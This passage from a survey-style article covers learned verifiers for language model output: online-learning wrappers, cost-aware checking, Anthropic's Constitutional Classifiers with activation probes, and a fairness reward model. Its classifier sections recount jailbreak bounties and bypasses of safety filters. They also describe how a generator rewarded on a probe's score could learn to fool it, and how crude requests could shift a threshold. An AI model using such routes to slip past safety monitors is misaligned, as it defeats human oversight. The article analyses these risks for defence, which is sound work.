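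For the 1,024 booking sites, the result is $\min(\gamma_s,\ 1023\,\gamma_c)$. The learner should accept unfamiliar sites unless one wrong acceptance is worse than 1,023 wrong rejections combined. A company might well consider the theft of its card details that bad. A traveller probably wouldn't say the same of one overnight flight, so a preference usually calls for a more permissive learner than a safety rule.

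The best policy can also vary within one rule. Suppose the company also has a list of 20 vendors, five of them banned. If a wrong acceptance is less than three times as bad as a wrong rejection, the learner should accept everything unfamiliar, and it makes at most six mistakes. If a wrong acceptance is between 3 and 1,023 times as bad, the learner should reject unfamiliar vendors but accept unfamiliar sites, and it makes at most 16 mistakes, only one of them a wrong acceptance. Above 1,023, it should reject everything unfamiliar, and it makes at most 1,038 mistakes, all wrong rejections. In the middle range, the learner treats the two lists differently, even though a wrong acceptance is equally bad on both, because risking one wrong acceptance on the sites can prevent 1,023 wrong rejections, while each of the five possible wrong acceptances on the vendors prevents only about three.

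### The wrapper around the generator

Balcan and colleagues then use the learned verifier for the step-by-step steering described earlier, in a system they call a wrapper. If the verifier rejects too many proposals at the same point, the wrapper returns "I don't know". The generator can adjust its proposals based on which steps the verifier has rejected, but it keeps no information from one request to the next.

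Suppose the generator has a 20% chance of proposing a good next step, and the plan has ten steps. On its own, it writes a correct plan with probability $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. With a perfect verifier and 40 tries per step, the chance of getting stuck at any one step is $0.8^{40}$, or about 0.013%. The wrapper then completes all ten steps correctly about 99.9% of the time.

The general rule for the number of tries is

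$$\left\lceil\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{NL}{\delta}\right\rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of a good next step, $L$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of generators, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of running out of tries through bad luck. In the example, a 1% risk requires 35 tries. With several generators, only one has to be good at any given step, so a company could combine one that handles flights well with another that understands visas.

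A real verifier has to be learned, and it is trained while the wrapper uses it. The developer runs the wrapper on a batch of requests with the current verifier, while the oracle supplies correct verdicts. If the wrapper completes a plan that contains a bad step, the learner updates on that soundness mistake. If the wrapper gives up, the learner updates on the verifier's first wrong verdict. Each update produces a new version of the verifier, and the developer then tests all the versions on fresh requests and keeps one with low rates of both errors.

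The procedure works because the mistake limit holds for any sequence of drafts, including drafts caused by the verifier's own rejections. If every version kept making frequent mistakes on new requests, the learner would soon exceed its limit. At least one version must therefore make few mistakes, and the procedure uses the second batch of requests to find it.

Let $M_s$ and $M_c$ be the learner's limits on soundness and completeness mistakes. The developer chooses a total error level $\varepsilon$, which splits in proportion to those limits:

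$$\varepsilon_s=\frac{\varepsilon M_s}{M_s+M_c},\qquad \varepsilon_c=\frac{\varepsilon M_c}{M_s+M_c}.$$

Let $\gamma$ be the share of requests for which the generator always has at least an $\alpha$ chance of a good next step. Training succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it does, the wrapper gives a wrong answer on at most a share $\varepsilon_s$ of new requests and answers "I don't know" on at most a share $(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon_c+\varepsilon_s+\delta$.

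For the 20 vendors and 1,024 booking sites, a learner allowed one soundness error has $M_s=1$ and $M_c=15$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 3.2% gives $\varepsilon_s=0.2\%$ and $\varepsilon_c=3\%$. If the generator is good enough on 95% of requests and $\delta$ is 1%, at most 0.2% of requests receive a wrong answer and at most 9.2% receive none. The first training batch takes about 4,000 requests, and testing takes more.

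The 0.2% limit is a share of all requests, including those the wrapper doesn't answer. In this example, at least 90.8% of requests get an answer, so at most 0.22% of released answers are wrong. If the generator were good enough on only 10% of requests, the wrapper might answer as few as 5.8% of all requests. The 0.2% limit would still hold, but wrong answers could then make up as much as 3.4% of released answers.

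Like the guarantee for the trustable verifier, this guarantee doesn't cover a user who hunts for requests that the verifier handles badly. A learner with a budget of one soundness error makes that error only once because the oracle corrects it. But the verifier no longer changes after training, so a deployed verifier with a blind spot can make the same error repeatedly.

An always-sound learner avoids both problems. Its $M_s$ is zero, so $\varepsilon_s$ is also zero for any request and any generator, as long as one candidate is perfect. But in the example, $M_c$ rises from 15 to 1,038, which increases the first training batch from about 4,000 requests to about 260,000 at the same $\varepsilon$.

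### Why recordings of an expert are not enough

Balcan and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning, which here means recording an expert steering the generator and training a verifier to imitate the expert's verdicts, can fail badly. It would be more convenient than training the verifier while it steers the model, but recordings of an expert who never makes a mistake don't show what happens after one.

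The construction applies to the vendors and booking sites. Suppose the developer records 100 sessions, each with one proposal from the generator. The generator usually proposes a random booking site, but about one time in 40 it proposes a vendor. The recordings will typically include only two or three of the 20 vendors and fewer than 100 of the 1,024 sites, so the thief probably won't appear in them.

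If a verifier rejects a good proposal, this generator proposes the thief half the time from then on. The expert never rejects a good proposal, so the recordings contain no examples of this failure.

A verifier trained on these recordings has to decide whether to accept sites it has never seen. If it rejects most of them, it will turn down a large share of good proposals. If it accepts most of them, it will probably accept the thief when the generator proposes it. It then faces the same choice with unseen vendors. If it accepts them, it lets through the banned ones. If it rejects them, it also rejects good vendors, which triggers the failure mode, and the generator proposes the thief, which the verifier will probably accept.

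The theorem quantifies this dilemma. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class, which is six here, and let $m$ be the number of recorded sessions. A verifier trained by behaviour cloning must either reject good proposals at a constant rate, at least 4.7% in this construction, or have a soundness error of at least order $d/m$. Interactive training reduces the soundness error to about $1/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors, with a completeness error of about $d/m$. It succeeds because the learner's own wrong rejections trigger the failure mode during training. When the thief appears, the learner accepts it once, and the oracle's correction teaches the learner to reject it.

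So wrong rejections can cause harm. They usually lead only to another draft, but here that draft is the dangerous one. Real generators could plausibly do something similar, such as turning to obscure booking sites after the verifier rejects all the familiar ones. But this generator is contrived, and the theorem's constants are tiny. With 20 vendors and 100 sessions, it guarantees a soundness error of only about 0.02%. The theorem is useful for working out how the number of recordings must grow as rules become more complex, but it is little help in estimating how often a real system would fail.

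### How well the assumptions fit rules and preferences

Balcan and colleagues mention safety and user values as motivation and use trip planning as an example. They prove nothing specific to safety or user values, and they have no data from users.

For preferences, the main advantage is that the verifier needs few corrections. With the 32 possible tastes from the earlier example, a majority vote makes at most five mistakes over any number of trips, whereas learning from a fixed set took 130 labelled itineraries.

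However, this requires feedback in every round, including on options that the verifier rejected. A traveller sees only the itineraries that pass, so she can't correct the verifier when it rejects a flight she would have loved. Learning theorists call learning from such one-sided feedback "apple tasting", because you find out whether an apple is bad only by biting into it. Balcan and colleagues discuss work on this problem, but their protocol assumes that the oracle always reveals the answer. For safety rules, a company can come closer to full feedback by paying staff to review rejected drafts during training.

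Realizability is also easier to defend for a short written policy than for a person's taste, since people often give inconsistent answers about what they prefer. Even with a precise policy, the learner needs an oracle that makes no mistakes. Suppose the travel manager mistakenly marks a good booking site as the thief. The learner with one permitted error then discards every candidate except the one that forbids that site, and it will accept the real thief from then on. If she makes this mistake on 1% of good sites, there is a 63% chance that it happens within 100 verdicts. The always-sound learner fails after the opposite mistake, because approving the thief once eliminates the only candidate that forbids it. Balcan and colleagues list noisy feedback and imperfect candidate classes as open problems.

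The theory also assumes that the oracle can judge each step from the request and the steps before it. This works for many rules, including a limit on a running total, because the verifier sees the whole plan so far. But a step can break no rule and still make the plan impossible to finish. Suppose the $2,000 limit applies to the whole trip, and the generator books a $1,900 outbound flight when the cheapest return costs $400. The first booking is within the limit, but adding any return flight would exceed it. The wrapper can't undo the first booking, so it stops without finishing the plan. To avoid this, the oracle would have to reject the outbound flight for leaving no way to finish, which is harder to judge than whether the flight breaks a rule. Checking each step also doesn't catch a harmful project that a user splits across several innocent-looking requests, because the wrapper treats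 each request separately.

Violating the assumption about the generator does less harm. If the generator rarely proposes an acceptable step, the wrapper abstains more often, but the limit on wrong answers doesn't change. Abstaining is a good outcome for a request to commit fraud, but a travel assistant that abstains on most trips is useless.

Computation is a more serious obstacle. Even the majority vote needs a verdict from every remaining candidate on every step, which is feasible for 20 ready-made models but impossible for all the settings of a large neural network. The optimal algorithm takes even longer because it also has to compute dimensions for the candidates that would remain after each answer. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms may not be efficient and suggest looking for classes where faster ones exist.

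### Paying for fewer checks

Interactive training also takes a lot of human attention. In the example with 4,000 training requests, somebody has to check thousands of plans, and up to 350 proposed steps for each if the wrapper keeps retrying. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) instead keep the verifier fixed and learn when to rely on it. A quick verifier scores each answer from 0 to 1. The system accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest to a more demanding check that it treats as the truth. That check can be a user reading the answer and judging it by preferences and context she may never have put into words.

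The best thresholds depend on how bad each error is. Suppose a wrong acceptance is as bad as 20 costly checks and a wrong rejection is as bad as four. Suppose also that the scores are calibrated, so that 90% of answers scoring 0.9 are acceptable, and likewise for other scores. Measured in checks, the expected loss for an answer with score $w$ is $20(1-w)$ if the system accepts it, $4w$ if it rejects it, and 1 if it checks it. The system should accept answers scoring above 0.95, reject those below 0.25, and check those in between. Calibration alone does not guarantee fewer checks. If half the answers are acceptable, a verifier that scores every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the system would have to check them all.

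Verifier scores are often badly calibrated in practice, so Kiyani and colleagues propose an algorithm that adjusts its thresholds as it runs. Suppose the developer wants to accept at most 20% of bad answers without a check. When a check finds a bad answer, the acceptance threshold rises by 0.8 of a unit if the answer scored above it and falls by 0.2 otherwise. These changes balance when one bad answer in five scores above the threshold. The system also spot-checks a few of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject unchecked, because without spot checks it might never correct a wrong threshold. It gives these checks extra weight to make up for their rarity. The resulting limits on both error rates hold for any stream of requests and any verifier, up to a margin that shrinks as the stream gets longer.

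Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extend this to a pool of cheap verifiers. Their system picks one verifier for each answer and gradually shifts towards those that have agreed with the oracle at low cost. Each verifier has its own thresholds. The system also combines the verifier's score with the share of the generator's other answers to the same question that agree with this one. Hajihashemi and Shen prove similar limits on the error rates. They also prove that the average extra cost over the stream, compared with always using the best single verifier, shrinks towards zero.

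They tested the system on answers from GPT-4o-mini to 200 to 600 problems per task. The pool contained two small language models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, with costs set at 10% and 20% of an oracle check. The target for both error rates was 20%. The comparison systems used the method of Kiyani and colleagues with one of the two models:

| Task | Bad answers accepted, 1.5B alone | Bad answers accepted, 3B alone | Bad answers accepted, pool | Answers the pool sent to the oracle |
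|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Logic puzzles | 55.6% | 83.6% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| Trivia questions | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| Pairs of linear equations | 48.1% | 25.6% | 13.8% | 14.9% |

The pool met both targets on every task, at 26% to 37% of the cost of sending every answer to the oracle. The single verifiers missed the target for bad answers every time, probably because the guarantee's margin is still wide in such short streams. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from having two verifiers. On the competition problems, both models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so much of the improvement may come from the agreement signal. Hajihashemi and Shen credit the combination but don't test the parts separately.

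Agreement would be a poor signal for many safety rules, because five drafts can agree with one another and all break the fare limit. None of the four tasks involved safety or preferences, and a target of accepting one bad answer in five is far too loose for most safety rules. The spot checks would also need to change. In this system, a spot check that exposes a bad answer improves later decisions but doesn't stop that answer from going out, whereas in the original method the system follows the result of the check.

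These methods don't need a perfect candidate verifier, so they suit personal preferences better than the theory of Balcan and colleagues does. But they limit only the rate of bad answers, so the total can keep growing for as long as the system runs. A user could also manipulate the rate by submitting many crude requests that the system is sure to catch. Each obvious violation that a check finds below the acceptance threshold lowers the threshold a little, which could let a subtler request through.

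## Blocking harmful answers: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are learned verifiers that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence for them is empirical rather than a theorem like those of Balcan and colleagues. Paid attackers spent thousands of hours trying to bypass the classifiers, and Anthropic ran them on live traffic and published the refusal rate.

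### From written rules to labelled examples

Anthropic starts with a constitution, which here means a list of written rules describing allowed and forbidden content. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. The rules in Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. The list of allowed content is meant to keep the classifier from refusing everything that mentions chemistry.

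A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. To add variety, Anthropic has models translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, Anthropic adds harmless queries it collected from contractors.

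An answer counts as harmful because a language model wrote it to fit a forbidden category, not because a person labeled it, so the oracle is effectively a language model applying the rules. People write the rules and can check samples. This makes violations easy to produce, which is a big advantage given how many examples a verifier may need if it learns from good answers alone. But the classifier also learns the model's misreadings of the rules. And the theory of learning from a fixed set would at best guarantee accuracy on more synthetic examples of the same kind, not on what real attackers write.

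### Stopping an answer partway through

The first generation used two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. An input classifier checked the user's request, and an output classifier checked Claude's answer. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and users see the text immediately. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

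Each training answer has a single label, $y=1$ if it is harmful and $y=0$ if it isn't. For an answer of $T$ tokens, Sharma and colleagues trained the estimate $p_t$ after each token $t$ to match that label by minimising

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y\ln p_t+(1-y)\ln(1-p_t)\,\big],$$

plus a term that keeps the classifier good at predicting text. As training went on, they gradually replaced $p_t$ with the highest estimate up to that point, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. A harmless answer of 1,000 tokens gives the classifier 1,000 chances to stop it wrongly, and one is enough.

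Correctly flagging a harmful answer also doesn't help if the surrounding software fails to stop it. During the first round of testing, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

### The first generation in 2025

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype for two months, with rewards of up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

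An improved version had a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks about chemical weapons, and the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The system used 23.7% more compute with the classifiers, and its refusal rate on ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic reports that it was not statistically significant.

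In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 system, stage by stage

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the old design and compared it with three successors. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

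| System | Compute (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first screen, then a larger classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
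| Probe of the model's activations, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The old output classifier received only the answer, but an answer like "yes, the second option works better" could be advice on baking bread or on making a nerve agent, depending on the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the question first and then checks it together with the answer so far. This halved both the rate of vulnerabilities and the rate of refusals. It also raised compute by 50%, because a larger model had to read every answer.

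To reduce that compute, they added a small classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. This resembles the quick check of Kiyani and colleagues, except that the small classifier can only let an exchange through or escalate it, not reject it. A false alarm at this stage uses only a little extra compute, so the threshold can be low, and the screen escalated about 10% of traffic. The small classifier takes about a third as much compute to run as the large one. If the large classifier uses one unit per exchange, 100 exchanges take about 33 units for screening and 10 for the second look, so screening accounts for roughly 77% of the total. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, although much of this came from a newer and better-optimised large classifier, which by itself cut compute to a third.

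Screening reduces soundness because the large classifier never receives the harmful exchanges that the small one misses. The whole system therefore misses at least as many as its first stage does. To limit this, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

### Reading the model's activations

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. As Claude processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

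$$z_t = W^\top\psi_t + b.$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations from every layer at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and a higher $z_t$ means that the exchange looks more harmful. The probe is only a weighted sum of activations, though Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares it to reading Claude's "gut intuitions". Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than the 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

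Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If a harmful answer and a harmless one share the same innocent opening, and training penalises the probe equally at every token, the probe learns to score that opening at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this.

They average the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$. A single score of 10 among fifteen scores of −2 gives an average of −1.25, which still counts as harmless. They also weight the penalty at each token in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$. If a harmful answer scores −4 in its opening and 3 where the harm begins, the later tokens get $e^7$, or about 1,100 times, as much weight. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on any false alarm, which is appropriate because one false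 alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from earlier attackers, harmful answers got past the probe about 1.4% of the time, almost as good as the larger classifier. Combining the two worked better than either alone. It also beat a combination of two ordinary classifiers, probably because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. (The team chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges that it used for the comparison, which flatters the combinations somewhat, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.)

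In the finished system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict on that traffic combines both scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe's and 45% on the classifier's. The system uses 3.5% as much compute as the old design, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. The probe may be responsible for the increase, because on its own it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did.

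### How much the attack tests show

Attackers spent an estimated 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the finished system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak here meant one that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

One vulnerability is a very small number to base a rate on. If the finished system and the old design were equally vulnerable per attempt, there would still be about a 15% chance of the finished system doing this well or better, given the 14 vulnerabilities found between them and the number of attempts on each. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since attackers build on what they learn. Pooling all three newer systems gives eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the corresponding chance drops to about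 4.5%. So there is decent evidence that judging the question and answer together helps, but much less that the probe made the system harder to beat, as opposed to reducing the computation it needs.

The conditions also changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, and gave attackers example questions with marking schemes. The systems guarded different Claude models too, though the team doubts this matters much.

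A bigger problem is that a test with no successful attacks only shows that the people who took part didn't find one. Participants in the reward programme for the two-stage system without a probe found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort. The figure of one in 198,000 also isn't the probability that the next attack succeeds, because attackers choose what to try and can copy a method that worked for somebody else. A statistical certificate would need test cases that resemble later use, which are hard to get when later users are trying to do something new.

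When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Attackers have still found ways past safety classifiers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that one jailbreak led to US export controls, and that Anthropic then returned Fable 5 to users on about 1 July with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

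Repairs like this resemble the corrections in online learning, but they lack that theory's limit on the total number of errors. Anthropic has no oracle that reveals every mistake, so it learns about a jailbreak only if somebody reports it or its monitoring detects it.

### Refusals in live traffic

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It ran the system as a "shadow deployment", in which the filter scores conversations without affecting what users receive. If all the refused queries were harmless, the rate would amount to 5,000 wrong refusals in ten million harmless queries.

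Some of the refusals were presumably correct, but probably few. Suppose one query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. Ten million queries would then include 100 such attempts, and even if the filter caught every one, 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is. For a nerve agent, 49 wrong refusals for each correct one seems acceptable.

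Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that comparison is the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which came from a small sample and from rules about chemical weapons alone. The drop is about 32% compared with the rebuilt old design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic.

The mistakes also affect some users more than others. Somebody planning a holiday will probably never trigger the filter, while a toxicologist might do so every week. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry. An average over all traffic is therefore a poor measure of what those users experience.

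### A narrow set of rules

The refusal rate is low partly because hardly any ordinary conversation comes close to weapons chemistry, so the classifier can block borderline requests without affecting many people. In 2025, when Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to rules about all four kinds of weapon, refusals came to about 1.74% of live traffic. A rule against helping with fraud would be harder still to enforce, because ordinary requests for marketing emails, contracts and debt-collection letters often resemble requests for help with fraud.

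These classifiers also don't cover most of what people might want a verifier to check. They wouldn't flag a $2,400 fare or an overnight flight that the traveller had ruled out. The method might transfer, since a company could write rules about bookings, have a model generate good and bad itineraries, and train a classifier on them. (Other guardrails skip the training and read a customer's policy when they check an answer.) But none of the tests above show how well such a classifier would work. Teams can spend months refining rules about weapons because they are the same for every user, but nobody will put that much work into one traveller's flight preferences.

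### A checker that is partly inside the model

The verifiers in the earlier theories need only the text they are checking, but the probe also needs the generator's activations. If Anthropic replaces Sonnet 4.5 with a new model, it has to train a new probe, but it could keep the external classifier and only remeasure its error rates. An outside company that sees only Claude's text couldn't run the probe.

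In return, the probe gets information that isn't in the text. Anthropic argues that attackers can trick a model into writing something harmful more easily than they can manipulate its internal representations. The probe and the classifier make different mistakes, which is consistent with this argument. However, the probe was trained partly on an external classifier's verdicts, so it could inherit errors from them. And if the model doesn't represent some content as harmful, the probe may have nothing to detect. The external classifier might have caught that content, but it never receives exchanges that the probe lets through.

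Further training of the generator could change its activations and make the probe less accurate. Anthropic suggests feeding classifier signals directly into how a model generates answers, which would link the classifier and generator more closely. If a developer used the probe's score as a training reward, the generator could learn to produce activations that the probe scores as harmless. This is a version of the reward problem described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues didn't use the score as a reward, and their probe reads the activations without changing the model.

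Even the external part isn't very independent. Language models wrote the training examples, and the classifier is a fine-tuned Claude model. Lu and colleagues found that models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from models in their own family. Their tasks didn't involve weapons, but it is at least plausible that the classifier shares blind spots with the model it checks.

### What guards the models of late 2026

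Anthropic still uses filters of this kind on its newest models, but the action they trigger has changed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifier flags a request in one of these areas, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) identifies these models as Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A user whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, so a wrong flag does less harm and Anthropic can tolerate more of them.

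Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the model could give real help to someone developing a weapon. At launch, Fable 5's filters combined switched models in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and these filters also cover cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model.

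Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, switches to the weaker model over biology fell by about 85%. Because the rules are written, Anthropic can change what the verifier accepts by editing the text and running the process again, without asking people to relabel thousands of answers. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, though most biology research remains off limits. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards equally robust.

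Other current Claude models have narrower or broader filters depending on their capabilities. Anthropic (2026) treats Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and guards both with the same automated filters as Opus 5. The more capable Opus 5.5 has broader filters that also restrict biology research with both beneficial and harmful uses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model's cybersecurity filters temporarily have a wider safety margin while the company works to reduce false alarms.

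OpenAI has adopted a similar design. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) classes all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, with safeguards fitted to each model. NeuralTrust, a security company that reviewed the card, describes new classifiers that read the activations of the two larger models during generation. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* also describes automated and human review, which can lead to account suspension. This lets OpenAI act against people who repeatedly seek harmful answers, which a verifier that judges each answer separately can't do.

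## Choosing among several sampled answers by a verifier's score

Anthropic's filters evaluate one answer at a time. A verifier's scores can also be used to choose among several answers sampled for the same request. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, used this approach to make a language model's decisions fairer. Their system has the model reason through the same case 32 times, for example to decide whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. A learned verifier, the Fairness Reward Model, scores how fair each chain of reasoning is. The system then takes a vote among the 32 conclusions, giving more weight to those reached by fairer reasoning.

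An ordinary majority vote usually makes a language model more accurate, but if most of the 32 chains rely on the same stereotype, the winning answer will reflect it.

### How the Fairness Reward Model works

The training questions come from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model fills in missing information with a stereotype. One question asks which of two people is lazy when the text gives no indication, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Hall and colleagues took 4,395 of these questions and had four Llama models write many chains of reasoning for each, for a total of 255,000 steps. GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of the steps as biased and the rest as unbiased, so the oracle was a language model, as it was for Anthropic's classifiers. Training a one-billion-parameter model to predict the labels took about two hours on four GPUs.

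For a new case, the verifier gives every step a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means fair, and the system averages the scores within each chain. If chain $k$ has the average score $r_k$, its vote has the weight

$$w_k=\frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}},$$

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. The setting $\tau$ is known as the temperature.

Suppose one chain concludes "no" with a score of 0.9 and two conclude "yes" with scores of 0.6 each. At a temperature of 1, the "no" chain has 1.35 times the weight of each "yes" chain, so "yes" wins with about 60% of the total. At a temperature of 0.1, the "no" chain has 20 times the weight of each "yes" chain, so "no" wins with 91%. The winner changes at a temperature of about 0.43.

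A high temperature makes the votes nearly equal, which keeps the accuracy gained from consensus. A low temperature gives almost all the weight to the highest-scoring chain, so the system behaves like best-of-n and selects the answer by its fairness score. Hall and colleagues mostly used 0.2. When they lowered the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2, the gaps between groups shrank on all three of their tasks. Lowering it further to 0.01 helped on two tasks but not on the third, comment moderation.

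Unlike the wrapper that retries step by step and can abstain, this vote always produces a decision, even if all 32 chains are biased. Because it averages step scores, a chain can also score well despite a bad step. One biased step that scores 0.4 among three that score 0.9 gives an average of 0.775. The biased step remains if the chain has six more harmless steps that score 0.9, but the average rises to 0.85.

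The average also does not reflect whether a step influenced the conclusion. In one recidivism case, a chain that mentioned a racial statistic but based its decision on other factors scored 0.7443, while a chain that used the defendant's race in its final assessment scored 0.7450.

### How good the labels are

Three members of the team each labelled 100 steps. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs 75% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88% of the time.

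Much of the 75% agreement could arise by chance, because most steps are unbiased. GPT-4o-mini labels about 79% of steps "unbiased", and two people who each gave that label to a random 79% of steps would agree 67% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It averaged 0.61 between the human labellers but only 0.23 between them and GPT-4o-mini. A kappa of 0.23 is weak by most standards, though Hall and colleagues call the agreement substantial and attribute some of the low kappas to the shortage of biased steps.

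Training on many labels can average out random mistakes, but systematic ones are harder to fix, and Hall and colleagues found several. GPT-4o-mini flagged some harmless steps just because they named a group, missed implicit bias, and often failed to detect when a chain included made-up details that fit a stereotype.

### Results on three kinds of decision

Hall and colleagues tested the verifier on tasks it hadn't seen in training. They measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups. Equalized odds, the stricter of their two standards, requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. In the recidivism task, a false positive is someone the model rates as high-risk who doesn't reoffend.

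| Decision | Groups differ by | Fairness gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this defendant reoffend? | Race | False-positive gap down 25% to 75% | No significant loss |
| Should this comment be removed? | Religion mentioned | Equalized-odds gap down more than 10 points, from over 60 | Up about 4 points |
| Should this comment be removed? | Sexual orientation mentioned | Down by up to 40% | Up about 4 points |
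| What is this person's profession? | Gender | True-positive gap down more than 20% | No significant loss |

(The last task is meant to represent screening job candidates, although all the model does is read a biography and choose among four professions.)

These are good results for such a small verifier trained on such noisy labels. The main alternative, prompting the model to avoid bias, helped in some cases but made decisions much less accurate. Using an untrained model of the same size to score the steps also did worse than the trained verifier on fairness and accuracy.

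The remaining gaps are large. The equalized-odds gap is the sum of the differences in true positive and false positive rates, so it can reach 200 points. For religion, it started above 60 points and fell by at most 40%, which leaves at least 36.

Hall and colleagues also tested the verifier on reasoning by Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family. On the recidivism task, accuracy rose by more than 10% and the equalized-odds gap shrank, but the gap in true positive rates was wider than under a plain majority vote. On the professions task, the gender gap fell by about a third, and most of the accuracy gain from voting remained.

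### Why fair-looking steps can give unequal error rates

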